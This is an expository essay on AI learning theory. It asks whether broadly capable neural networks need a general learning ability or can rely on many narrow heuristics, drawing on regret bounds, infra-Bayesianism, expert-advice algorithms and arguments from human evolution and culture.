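# Do Capable Neural Networks Need a General Learning Ability, or Are Many Narrow Heuristics Enough?

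## Regret guarantees and the two accounts of capable networks

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a large body of examples, or until it scores well on a set of tasks. They do not write the rules the network follows. These networks translate between languages, write software and answer questions about law and medicine, and often a single network does all of this.

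Researchers disagree about what that breadth implies. The general-learner account holds that nothing can do well on so many different tasks without something close to a general learning ability, meaning that the system starts out ignorant of its situation, learns about it from experience, and then acts well. The heuristics account holds that a network can do very well with many narrow rules, called heuristics, each of which fits part of the training data and is unreliable outside it. The two kinds of network can behave identically on the training data but differ when conditions change, which is when people most want to know how far to trust the network.

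Networks are usually trained by gradient descent. The trainer runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇Loss(w), where η is a small step size and the gradient ∇Loss(w) gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change in each weight. This moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure then repeats with a new batch, often millions of times. The loss measures the network's answers only on the training examples, so two networks that agree on every training input have the same loss, even if they disagree on every other input. Which one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights, the network's architecture and the biases of the procedure itself. So on either account, training produces good behaviour outside the training data only as a by-product.

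### Regret and learnable classes

Reinforcement learning theory gives an exact version of the general-learner account. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation, and the history is the list of all actions and observations so far. An environment is a function that takes a history and a new action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. A policy is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible next action. Text prediction also fits this framework, with each prediction as an action that has no effect on what comes next.

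*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) has a bird for its agent. The bird can step on any of three levers, and a hidden mechanism drops seeds with a fixed probability for each lever. A step that brings seeds costs 0 and a step that brings none costs 1. The total loss over an endless life is

L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …)

where ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ are the losses at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later losses count for less. The 1 − γ in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. Write L(π, e) for the expected total loss of policy π in environment e. The regret of π in e is

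R(π, e) = L(π, e) − min L(π′, e)

with the minimum over all policies π′. In other words, regret compares the bird with an all-knowing bird that knew the best lever from the start.

A bird has to risk some regret to find out which lever is best. If it always steps on the lever with the best record so far, it may give up on the best lever after two unlucky tries and never discover the mistake. A better policy mostly uses the lever with the best record and keeps trying the others, more and more rarely but without ever stopping. Exploring for a fixed number of steps adds less regret when γ is closer to 1. For example, wasting the first ten steps adds at most 1 − γ¹⁰, which is about 0.096 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.01 when γ is 0.999.

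Learning theorists use this to define learnability. A hypothesis class is a set of environments, any of which might be the true one. The class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to 0 in every environment of the class as γ tends to 1. The same family has to work for every environment because the agent does not know which one it is in. For example, the class of all lever boxes like the bird's is learnable.

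Some very small classes of environments are not learnable. The same introduction gives an example from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in which a first move to the left leads to heaven, with a loss of 0 at every step forever, and a first move to the right leads to hell, with a loss of 1 at every step forever. This environment and a second one with left and right swapped form a class of two. A policy that goes left first with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. The best policy for each environment has a loss of 0, so these losses are also the regrets. They add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more for any p. Letting γ approach 1 does not help, because the policy can find out which environment it is in only after its first move, which it cannot undo.

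A trap is a state, like hell, that the agent cannot leave and that keeps its regret high forever. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an overview of a research programme on the mathematics of agents, Vanessa Kosoy (2023) points out that the real world has traps, since jumping off a cliff is often irreversible. The usual theorems rule out traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Even without traps, learning can be extremely slow. In another of Kosoy's examples, the agent has to type an n-bit password and starts again after each wrong attempt. With 20 bits, it needs about half a million attempts on average, and no strategy does better.

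No policy has low regret in every environment, so every regret guarantee is relative to a hypothesis class. Anyone who calls a system a general learner therefore needs to say what it is general over.

### Averages and worst cases

There are two ways to sum up a policy's regret over a class. The worst-case way is to give a bound that holds in every environment of the class. The average-case way, also known as Bayesian, starts from a prior, which assigns each environment e a probability ζ(e), and takes the weighted mean

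BR(π) = Σ ζ(e) R(π, e).

A policy that minimizes this mean is Bayes-optimal. Because regret is never negative, a low mean also limits the regret in each environment, with R(π, e) at most BR(π) / ζ(e). If the mean is 0.01, regret is at most 0.02 in an environment with prior probability one half. In an environment with prior probability one in a thousand, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1.

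The difference between Bayes-optimality and learning can fade when an agent is very patient. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* includes a proof that Bayes-optimal policies learn any learnable countable class, provided that the prior gives every member some weight. With traps, the difference remains. If the prior gives probability 0.4 to the heaven-or-hell environment and 0.6 to its opposite, the Bayes-optimal policy goes right, for an expected loss of 0.4. But if the first environment is the true one, the policy leads to an eternity in hell. Similarly, Hutter's idealised agent AIXI averages over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones, and has no regret guarantee over that class because the class is full of traps.

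Kosoy wants worst-case guarantees because people observe only one universe, and good average performance over an ensemble of possible universes does not explain success in this one. The argument has some force, but training seems to provide something much closer to an average-case guarantee. A network with a low mean loss over its training tasks has something like low Bayesian regret, with the training mixture as the prior. By the inequality above, we can infer a good deal about its performance on common tasks, little about rare ones, and nothing about tasks absent from training. Average-case guarantees may still be enough for some purposes. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that any agent with low average-case regret must have a world model, an internal representation from which it can predict the consequences of actions.

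### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

All of this assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. That assumption normally fails for agents in the real world. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) shows what can go wrong with an agent that watches coin flips and assumes a single coin with a fixed, unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, the agent gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, its estimate settles at 1/2, which is the right frequency but misses the pattern. If the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the estimate never settles. It swings between roughly 2/3 and 1/3, and at the start of each new run the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur in that run.

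A bigger hypothesis class does not solve this problem. An agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains the agent, since the model would have to be larger than the agent itself, and an agent with a perfect forecast of its own next action could do the opposite. A comment under the article fairly objects that learning does not always require simulating the truth. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest clique in a graph (a set of points that all connect to one another) or the size of the largest set of points with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, yet querying the function once with a fully connected graph reveals which one it returns. The reply to the comment is that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.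 The reply seems right for an agent in the open world.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, deals with the problem by changing what counts as a hypothesis. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP that an ordinary hypothesis gives an event one probability, while an infra-Bayesian one can give an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.45. In richer settings the interval becomes a convex set of probability distributions, one that contains every mixture of its members. Such a set can describe the world in part. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in an endless sequence is zero corresponds to the set of all distributions under which those bits are zero. The odd-numbered bits are unconstrained and may even be uncomputable.

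The agent finds each policy's worst expected result over the set and picks the policy whose worst result is best, which is called the maximin rule. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a numerical example. Two yes-or-no questions have independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. Another player, Omega, picks which question to ask and can predict both the answers and the agent's bets. The agent may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse. A correct bet pays 1.10 dollars and a wrong one loses 1 dollar. Under any single distribution, either yes or no has a probability of at least a half, so betting on the likelier answer looks worth at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars, and a Bayesian agent bets. But the agent's bets are right on both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask a question the agent will get wrong, so the true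 average is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars a round. The Bayesian agent can avoid this loss only by supposing that its own bet alters the answer. An infra-Bayesian agent uses the set of all distributions with fair, independent answers and any pattern in Omega's choices. Betting on both questions then has a worst case of −0.475 and refusing has a worst case of 0, so the agent refuses.

The agent keeps a prior over many such sets, averages across them, and takes the worst case only within each. As evidence builds up for a hypothesis that rules out most disasters, that hypothesis comes to dominate the agent's plans. If the agent instead took the worst case over everything conceivable, it would be paralyzed.

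The guarantee itself is a modification of ordinary regret. For a set Θ of environments, let L(π, Θ) be the largest loss that π has in any member of Θ, and let R(π, Θ) be L(π, Θ) minus the smallest value that any policy achieves. If the true environment e lies anywhere in Θ, then

L(π, e) ≤ min L(π′, Θ) + R(π, Θ).

An agent with low regret for Θ does nearly as well as the best worst-case result achievable across the environments in Θ. If Θ contains only one environment, this is the ordinary regret guarantee. If Θ contains every environment, the worst case is so bad that the guarantee is empty. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on how much the true hypotheses constrain the environment.

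In a later AXRP episode, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the host Daniel Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy answered that an average is a single distribution again, so the guarantee covers only environments that match the prior; in the bit example, odd bits that fit no hypothesis can also spoil the agent's beliefs about the even bits. This happens only with some priors. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showing that a version of Solomonoff induction, which considers all programs and gives shorter ones more weight, learns a computable rule for part of a sequence even when the rest is uncomputable. However, Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so no real system runs it.

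Another approach is to prove that an agent does about as well as the nearest hypothesis in its class permits, minus a penalty that grows with that hypothesis's distance from the truth. Kosoy treats this as a special case of the infra-Bayesian scheme. As of 2023, infra-Bayesian regret results covered simple settings, chiefly a generalisation of the lever problem, and Kosoy listed extending them to full reinforcement learning as future work.

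### The claim and its rival

The disputed claim is that any sufficiently capable learner must approximately satisfy a guarantee of this kind. More precisely, the claim is that some hypothesis class has two properties: nearly every environment of practical interest fits an informative member of the class, and every learner above a certain level of capability has small regret for every member over the lengths of time in which it operates.

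Two parts of this are conjecture. The first is that a suitable class exists. Kosoy wants a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough for the real world, and keeps good policies feasible to compute. The known classes with efficient algorithms, such as environments with a small number of states, fall well short of that. Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers, the networks behind current language models, already learn a class of this sort, but that is a guess. The second is the claim of necessity in the word "must". Kosoy's reasons for it start from the range of human abilities and need separate examination.

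The word "learner" is also ambiguous. It may mean the training process, which turns data into weights, or the finished network, which can adapt to its input while its weights stay fixed. A guarantee for one does not imply a guarantee for the other.

The heuristics account holds that a network can perform well on its training distribution, including on new examples from it, by combining many rules that each work on a limited range of inputs, without any single procedure that covers the whole task. For any class as broad as the one above, such a network has large regret for some members, and even a perfect training score does not limit how large that regret can be.

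The general-learner account claims that every sufficiently capable system has a regret guarantee, so one capable system without the guarantee refutes it. Defenders can always reply that the system was not capable enough, so the claim has content only if they fix the required level of capability beforehand, using a measure other than the guarantee itself. Finding heuristics inside a network does not refute the claim, since a large collection of rules might together have low regret over a broad class of environments. A failure on some environment in that class would count against it, if everyone had already agreed that the system was capable.

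### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now meets. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting, for instance when the input distribution shifts or an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt. Shifts differ a good deal in what a system must do to handle them.

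The mildest change is in how often each input occurs. The same inputs appear and the right answers stay the same, but rare cases become common. Suppose a network is always right on 99% of its training inputs and always wrong on the other 1%, so its average error is 1%. If the cases it gets wrong come to make up half of all inputs, the same network's error rises to 50%.

New combinations of familiar parts are a harder test. For example, a network that has seen plenty of French and plenty of tax law might get a question about tax law in French. Problems can also be new because they take more steps, as when a network that learned addition on numbers of up to five digits has to add twenty-digit numbers. The rule of addition is the same, so a network that had learned the rule and could carry it out at that length would add them correctly.

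A change in causes is different in kind, because answers that used to be right become wrong. Suppose someone rewires the bird's levers so that the most rewarding one becomes the least rewarding. A fixed preference that fitted the old wiring no longer helps, and the bird has to notice the change and start exploring again.

The last case is adversarial inputs, where a person or a program searches for an input that makes the system fail. The frequency of failures no longer matters, because the attacker needs only one input that causes a failure, even if it is one in a billion and failing on it has no visible effect on the training loss.

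## What separates a heuristic from an algorithm and from a learner

Very different mechanisms can give exactly the same answers. For example, a system trained only on sums of two whole numbers below 1,000 could get all of those sums right using any of several kinds of mechanism.

The crudest method is a lookup table, which stores each question with its answer. There are 1,000 × 1,000 ways to pair two whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a table with a million entries is enough to add them. It can't answer 1,000 + 1 because it has no entry for that sum. A table for numbers of up to 20 digits would need 10⁴⁰ entries, far more than any computer could hold.

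A heuristic is a simple rule that gives a useful answer on a limited range of inputs and is unreliable outside it. One example is the rule that a number in the 340s plus a number in the 80s is between 420 and 438. This rule covers 100 entries of the table in one line, but it gives only a range, not the exact sum, and it does not apply to 512 + 85.

A collection of heuristics combines the outputs of many such rules. For 347 + 85, the rule about the 340s and the 80s leaves 19 candidates. Another rule, that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 5 ends in 2, cuts them to 422 and 432. A third rule applies when the last digits of a number in the 340s and a number in the 80s add up to ten or more. It puts the sum at 430 or more, which leaves 432. None of the rules computes the sum, and they can run in any order. Each rule might add a little support to every answer it allows, and the answer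 with the most support would win. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, report single units in language models that work much like this. With enough rules, the collection can be right on every sum below 1,000. On 5,347 + 85, only the rule that the sum ends in 2 applies.

An algorithm for a task is a finite procedure that gives the right answer to every instance of the task, however large. Column addition, as taught in school, is an example. It adds the last digits, writes down the final digit of the result, carries 1 if the result is ten or more, and repeats this one column to the left. It needs answers for only 200 cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry), and it adds 20-digit numbers by repeating the same step 20 times. But it only works in base ten. In base eight, where a column overflows at eight, 27 + 35 is 64. Ordinary column addition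 gives 62, and correcting the answer doesn't change the procedure.

A learner uses examples or corrections to acquire a rule it did not have. After seeing a few base-eight sums with their answers, a suitable learner can add correctly in base eight. Some learners are very narrow. A program that has column addition built in and infers only the base, from two to ten, can learn only nine tasks. A general learner would also have to be able to learn multiplication, chess and tax law.

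### The heuristics hypothesis

The 2024 post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, by the pseudonymous writer Sodium, states a deliberately strong version of the heuristics account. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data, such as a logical operation, a piece of arithmetic or a lookup. Each layer of a network contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. Sodium's "all there is" claim is that such a collection is a useful model of what a network computes, and that networks handle new inputs by combining learned heuristics in new ways. The "all you need" claim, which Sodium is less sure of, is that learning many heuristics and how to combine them is enough to reach human-level AI and go beyond it. The hypothesis allows for networks that search or plan, as long as heuristics do the searching and planning.

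Because this definition puts no limit on a heuristic's range, column addition also counts as a collection of heuristics, since it consists of 200 lookups and an instruction to move left. So does any other program. Sodium concedes that with a large enough bag anything breaks down into heuristics, which makes the hypothesis consistent with every view of how future systems will behave. Sodium falls back on a claim they consider easier to refute, that people will be able to understand the heuristics and how they fit together.

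A commenter under the post objected that a hypothesis compatible with everything explains nothing, and that the fallback claim does not follow from it. Logic gates are easy to understand individually, but a computer built from them is not. Sodium replied that automated tools could do much of the interpreting, that nobody would need to understand very many heuristics at once, and that the decomposed network should at least be easier to understand than the original. The commenter then suggested restrictions that would give the hypothesis some content, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others below it and influence fewer than five above it, or to take in and pass on no more than 30 bits. Sodium agreed that the hypothesis did not yet make many concrete predictions but preferred to wait for more experiments.

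The objection holds for the post's definition, but it is much weaker against the definition in which a heuristic has a limited range. Under that definition, anyone who claims that a network adds by heuristics has to name the sums on which each rule is useful, and other people can check. The lookup for 7 + 5 in column addition is not a heuristic in this sense, because it applies wherever a 7 stands above a 5, in any column of a sum of any length.

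The rules in a collection of heuristics should also be independent, so that removing one harms only the sums in its range. Column addition lacks this independence. Two random digits add up to less than ten 55% of the time, so a random three-digit sum involves no carrying with probability 0.55³, or about 17%. For 20-digit sums the probability is about six in a million. Without the carrying step, the procedure therefore gets about 83% of three-digit sums wrong and practically all of the long ones. A collection of heuristics would lose far less from the removal of one rule, though the results are harder to interpret in practice because rules can overlap, and the remaining ones may still handle some of the removed rule's sums.

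Finally, a collection of rules should fail abruptly on numbers outside the ranges the rules cover. If the rules cover numbers below 1,000, performance would drop from nearly perfect to nearly useless within a digit or two. An algorithm that makes occasional errors also does worse on longer sums, but its accuracy declines gradually. If it gets each column right 99% of the time, it gets 97% of three-digit sums and 82% of 20-digit sums right.

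A network fails all of these tests if its rules work in every column, depend on one another and still work at lengths that were not in its training data. It then adds by an algorithm, however many simple steps somebody can find in it. The evidence is also biased because, as Sodium points out, simple heuristics are easier for researchers to find than complicated structures. We should therefore expect more reports of heuristics whichever account is true.

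### Behaviour and mechanism

Testing whether rules are independent requires examining the network's internals. Philosophers have long asked whether such an examination is ever necessary if the behaviour is good enough. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine that converses well without thinking. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out how a particular person would reply. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

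Block's machine responds sensibly to whatever anyone types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. One objection is that, by this reasoning, any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. Block answers that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do even though their parents helped to produce it. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), rejects Block's conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

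Richard Ngo uses a version of the machine in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), which criticises the idea that an ideal Bayesian reasoner is a good guide to real reasoning. Ngo's version stores the best action for every input sequence that takes less than a million years to observe. For a million years it would act exactly like an ideal superintelligent agent, without doing anything like reasoning. Ngo compares it to the optimal tabular policy in reinforcement learning, a complete table of best actions. Researchers can prove theorems about such tables and calculate them for tiny environments, but for any interesting environment the table is too large to learn. Ngo concludes that an idealised version of a process may be a different kind of thing from the process itself.

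A commenter objected that the same reasoning would rule out thermodynamics, since it describes the limit of infinitely many particles. Ngo answered that some idealisations do work well, but nobody had yet shown this by experiment for intelligence, and that until someone does, proofs are easy to overrate because they look like concrete progress. The warning also applies to regret guarantees. A big enough table can represent any policy, even the behaviour of a learner. For example, one entry might cover a history of ten base-eight sums with their answers, followed by a new sum, and store the correct base-eight answer as the action. Such a table can have low regret over a very broad class of environments.

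Kosoy's approach accepts definitions of this kind. A regret guarantee specifies what an agent must do but not how. Kosoy works this way because people can still only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but they ought to be able to state what an intelligent agent is, since something made them want to study such agents. The requirement can still lead to conclusions about mechanism. Kosoy notes that the regret criterion refers only to how well the agent does, but the algorithms Kosoy uses to prove regret bounds rely on posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then updates. These algorithms therefore use models of the environment even though the criterion does not require any.

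A network's size also limits which mechanisms could explain its behaviour. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a network with a trillion weights cannot store a sum for each. If it adds such numbers reliably, it must contain something far more compact than a table. A collection of rules could be enough only if each rule covered an enormous range of inputs, and rules like that are hard to tell apart from the steps of an algorithm.

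### Fixed rules with a regret guarantee

The heuristics account describes a system's mechanism and a regret guarantee describes its behaviour, so one system can fit both. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory, provides a proof. In each of T rounds, a learner faces a question and N fixed rules each propose an answer. The learner chooses one rule to follow at random, with probabilities it can adjust between rounds. The correct answer is then revealed, and each rule receives a loss between 0 and 1. Regret is the learner's total expected loss minus the total loss of the single rule that does best over all T rounds.

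A method called Hedge gives each rule the weight e^(−ηL), where L is the rule's total loss so far and η is a positive number that sets how fast the weights react. It follows each rule with a probability proportional to its weight. With η = √(8 ln N / T), its regret against the best rule is at most

√((T ln N) / 2),

a result of Freund and Schapire's that Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, sets out. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074. Each mistake cuts a rule's weight by about 7%, and a rule with 100 more mistakes than another has less than a thousandth of its weight. The bound comes to about 186, or 0.019 a round.

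The proof follows the total weight of all the rules, which starts at N. In a round where the learner's expected loss is ℓ, the total shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous size. If the learner's total expected loss over T rounds is A, the final weight is therefore at most N e^(−ηA + η²T/8). It is also at least the weight of the best rule alone, e^(−ηB), where B is that rule's total loss. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

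A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A large η makes the first term small and the second large. The chosen η minimizes the total by making the two terms equal, at about 93 each in the example.

The bound holds even if an opponent picks the questions, because the proof doesn't depend on where they come from. No other method can do much better. Seldin shows in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) that if a coin flip decides whether each rule is right, every learner loses half the rounds on average, while the luckiest rule does better by an amount that approaches √((T ln N)/2) as N and T grow. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that even when T isn't known in advance, a steadily falling η keeps regret below √(T ln N), about 263 in the example.

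A collection of fixed, narrow rules with a simple weighting scheme therefore has a proved regret guarantee. That guarantee is relative to the best single rule, so if even the best of 1,000 addition heuristics is wrong on 90% of sums, the learner may be wrong on nearly 92%. One improvement is to sort the questions into ten ranges and run a separate copy of Hedge in each. With 1,000 questions per range, each copy has regret of at most 59, and the total is at most 588, or 0.059 a round. This regret is measured against the best patchwork, which uses whichever rule is best in each range.

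Comparing the learner with a single rule is also a weak test when conditions change. Suppose the first 5,000 questions are short sums and the next 5,000 are long ones. One rule gets every short sum right and every long one wrong, and another does the reverse. Each rule loses 5,000 overall. If no other rule does better, the guarantee allows the learner to lose 5,186, though a learner that switched rules at the right moment would lose almost nothing. Neuteboom describes the usual remedy, which is to start fresh copies of Hedge at many different times and let a second weighting scheme choose among them. The copies run on intervals of doubling length, so only 14 are active in round 10,000. The aim is for regret over any stretch of rounds to grow only with the square root of the stretch's length times ln T.

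The learner also needs enough feedback. If it learns only the loss of the rule it followed, as the bird learns only the result of the lever it stepped on, it can use EXP3, which has a bound of √(2NT ln N). For 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 11,754, which exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. A variant, EXP4, does better when many rules propose the same few answers. If the task is to give one digit of a sum and the learner is told only "right" or "wrong", that feedback applies to every rule that proposed the digit. Seldin's bound for EXP4 with K possible answers is √(2KT ln N), which with ten digits is about 1,175, or 0.12 a round.

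Kosoy has considered this kind of shortcut in connection with infra-Bayesian guarantees. An algorithm based on EXP3 could treat each whole policy as a lever and would eventually satisfy a regret bound. Kosoy sees this as blind trial and error among policies that lacks the important ability to exploit regularities in the world. For example, a policy for adding two single digits assigns one of 19 possible answers to each of 100 questions, so there are 19¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10¹²⁸. EXP3's bound would become informative only after more rounds than that. A learner that notices that raising either number by one always raises the sum by one can answer all 100 questions from a single example.

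A regret guarantee does not by itself make a system a general learner, because a weighted list of fixed rules can have one. For the general-learner account to hold, the guarantee must cover regularities nobody listed in advance and take effect within the time a real system has.

### Where a learner might sit

A general learner might be the training process or the finished network. A finished network might learn through further training or from a long input.

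Gradient descent is clearly a broad learner in some sense, since the same procedure produces a network that adds in base eight when trained on base-eight sums and one that translates when trained on translated texts. Every network it produces could still be a collection of heuristics. Gradient descent learns only during training, and it may need an enormous number of examples.

A trained network might have become good at learning, meaning that a little further training is enough to give it a new skill. Sodium guesses that training on human ratings of a model's answers needs so little data because it mostly changes how existing heuristics combine, which should be easier than learning new ones. In a footnote, Sodium instead suggests that the most advanced models may be good at learning by the end of pretraining, their long first phase of training on text. One could test this by comparing how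 many example sums a trained network and an untrained one each need to learn base-eight addition.

A network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour as it works through a long context, the input it is given. For example, the context might contain 1,000 base-eight sums with answers, followed by a new sum. Language models do respond to examples in this way, but they could be applying a weighting scheme like Hedge to rules they had already learned in training. Such a network would learn base eight only if base eight was among its rules.

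The expert-advice bounds also show how much learning within a context can depend on earlier training. With ten examples and 1,000 equally weighted rules, Hedge's bound is 5.9 mistakes out of ten, which is nearly worthless. If the best rule instead starts with a share p of the total weight, ln(1/p) replaces ln N in the bound, provided that η is set to match. When training has already given the right rule half the weight, the bound for ten examples falls to 1.9.

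## Whether broad competence needs a single core

Kosoy argues partly from human evolution that broad competence depends on something general. Natural selection shaped people under a narrow range of conditions, and they later did well under very different ones. When Kosoy first described the learning-theoretic programme in 2018, Kosoy took this as evidence that a strong AI could rest on simple mathematical principles rather than on an enormous pile of heuristics assembled by trial and error. Kosoy was less confident of this conclusion than of the separate belief that a mathematical theory of intelligence is possible.

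A reader objected that the human brain looks like such a pile of heuristics, so human success should count as evidence that heuristics are enough. Kosoy answered that trial and error certainly produced the brain, but that nobody knows what design resulted. The brain might contain a simple mathematical core, badly implemented and surrounded by older machinery, and that core might account for the breadth of human abilities.

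### Two views and a moon landing

Kosoy then set out two views. On View A, what people call intelligence is a simple algorithm that can solve any problem in some very broad natural domain. On View B, intelligence is a large number of unrelated algorithms, each suited to particular problems and produced only by fairly crude trial and error.

The argument compares how well the two views predict what happened. Its premises are that selection tested human ancestors on a limited set of problems, D₀, and that humans turned out to solve a much wider set, D, which includes landing on the moon. If View B is right, trial and error on D₀ should yield algorithms that solve D₀ but are only about as likely as a random algorithm to solve the rest of D. If View A is right, trial and error has a reasonable chance of finding M, which solves all of D, because M is short and short programs are easier to find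 by accident than long ones. So the moon landing should be surprising under View B but not under View A.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose someone starts out thinking View B is 99 times as likely as View A, and that a species like ours would reach the moon with probability one in a hundred on View A and one in a million on View B. The landing then multiplies the odds on View A by 10,000, from 99 to 1 against to about 101 to 1 in favour. The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure and on there being no third view.

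Even if M is simple, trial and error also might not find it. Suppose trial and error draws programs at random, each extra bit of length halves a program's probability, and selection keeps the first program that solves every problem in D₀. Let M be 10,000 bits long, and let a separate trick for each problem take 100 bits. If D₀ contains 30 problems, a bag of tricks takes 3,000 bits and is 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to be found as M. If D₀ contains 300 problems, the bag takes 30,000 bits and M is 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to be found. The two are equally likely at 100 problems.

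Evolution does not sample programs this way. It proceeds by small changes that each have to help, and a half-built core may be no use. Even so, the calculation reveals a tension in the argument. A narrower ancestral environment makes it more impressive that humans reached the moon, but it also makes selection less likely to have produced a core. View A is strongest if life on the savannah was already varied, with other people to outwit, new animals to track and changing climates to survive, but in that case the leap from D₀ to D was smaller than it looks.

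### Cumulative culture

No individual human could land on the moon. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, relying on several centuries of physics and chemistry. Anatomically modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for most of that time nobody built anything like a rocket. They took up farming about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago.

The same point came up in another exchange in the 2018 discussion. A critic said that dealing with CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. Kosoy thought this fitted the theory, because human history is very roughly like reinforcement learning in episodes, where each human life is one episode and later people use what earlier people learned. The critic replied that history is instead a process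 of summarising data, building models and communicating across generations. Kosoy answered that "reinforcement learning" here means only that the whole process satisfies a certain kind of performance guarantee, whatever goes on inside it.

If so, the guarantee applies to a society with schools, libraries and a division of labour, and the moon landing is weak evidence that it applies to any one brain. Culture also gives View B an explanation it lacked for how people get the tricks that solve the wide domain. These tricks no longer have to come from selection on the narrow domain, because millions of people can find new ones, test them and copy those that work.

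Culture does not remove the need for learning, though. Somebody still had to be able to learn orbital mechanics from a textbook, which chimpanzees cannot do however good the textbook is. Following an explanation of an arbitrary new subject is a very general ability, even if it is less demanding than discovering the subject alone. I think culture weakens the case that individuals explore unknown environments well, but not the case that they can absorb almost any rule that others have already found.

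The argument also applies poorly to neural networks. It relies on the gap between the problems humans evolved to solve and the ones they solved later. A network trained on a large share of everything people have written has been trained on rocket engineering, tax law and programming too, so its breadth is much less surprising than hunter-gatherers' descendants reaching the moon. Success on tasks very different from anything in its training data would be better evidence that a network has a core.

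### Between one core and many tricks

A commenter in the same discussion proposed a middle view that the odds calculation above did not include. On this view, intelligence is a large number of algorithms and innovations, each of which makes a person slightly more effective across a reasonably broad range of tasks. The commenter compared it to handling physical objects. The human body has many features that each help with a wide range of jobs, rather than a simple core that lets people manipulate anything or a separate trick for each object.

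Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core, roughly a spine, two jointed arms, two jointed legs, and hands with fingers. This core would probably be enough for nearly every kind of manipulation people can do, and the remaining details make it more efficient. Kosoy still found the middle view plausible. But only a few of the innovations probably matter if one ignores differences in efficiency, treating running times as equal up to a polynomial and regret bounds as equal up to logarithmic factors.

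That is a large concession, because polynomial factors can be enormous. For a problem of size 1,000, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs a million steps, and one that takes n⁵ steps needs 10¹⁵. At a billion steps a second, the first finishes in a millisecond and the second in about 11.5 days. An animal that took that long to react to a predator would not survive to reproduce. The details that Kosoy sets aside may therefore be most of what evolution, or gradient descent, has to get right.

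The moon landing is about as likely under the middle view as under View A, since broadly useful innovations stay useful in new places. Its probability is one in a hundred under each, so it doesn't favor either. It is evidence against the pure form of View B, in which the tricks have nothing in common.

The appendix *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* in the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* allows that the brain may use many fundamentally distinct mechanisms that evolved under different selection pressures, in which case no simple algorithm would explain it. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* describes the brain's relevant machinery as several interconnected learning and inference algorithms centred on the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. On that account, people have general learning machinery, but it has several parts.

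Broad competence may also require many algorithms because problems differ in their regularities. Some regularities, such as the usefulness of updating on evidence, appear in almost every problem, and others appear in only a few. Solving a problem in reasonable time may require using several of its regularities at once, and no algorithm can quickly exploit every regularity of every problem. A capable system could then be a long list of methods that nobody can compress much further. This argument does not establish how long the list has to be for the actual world.

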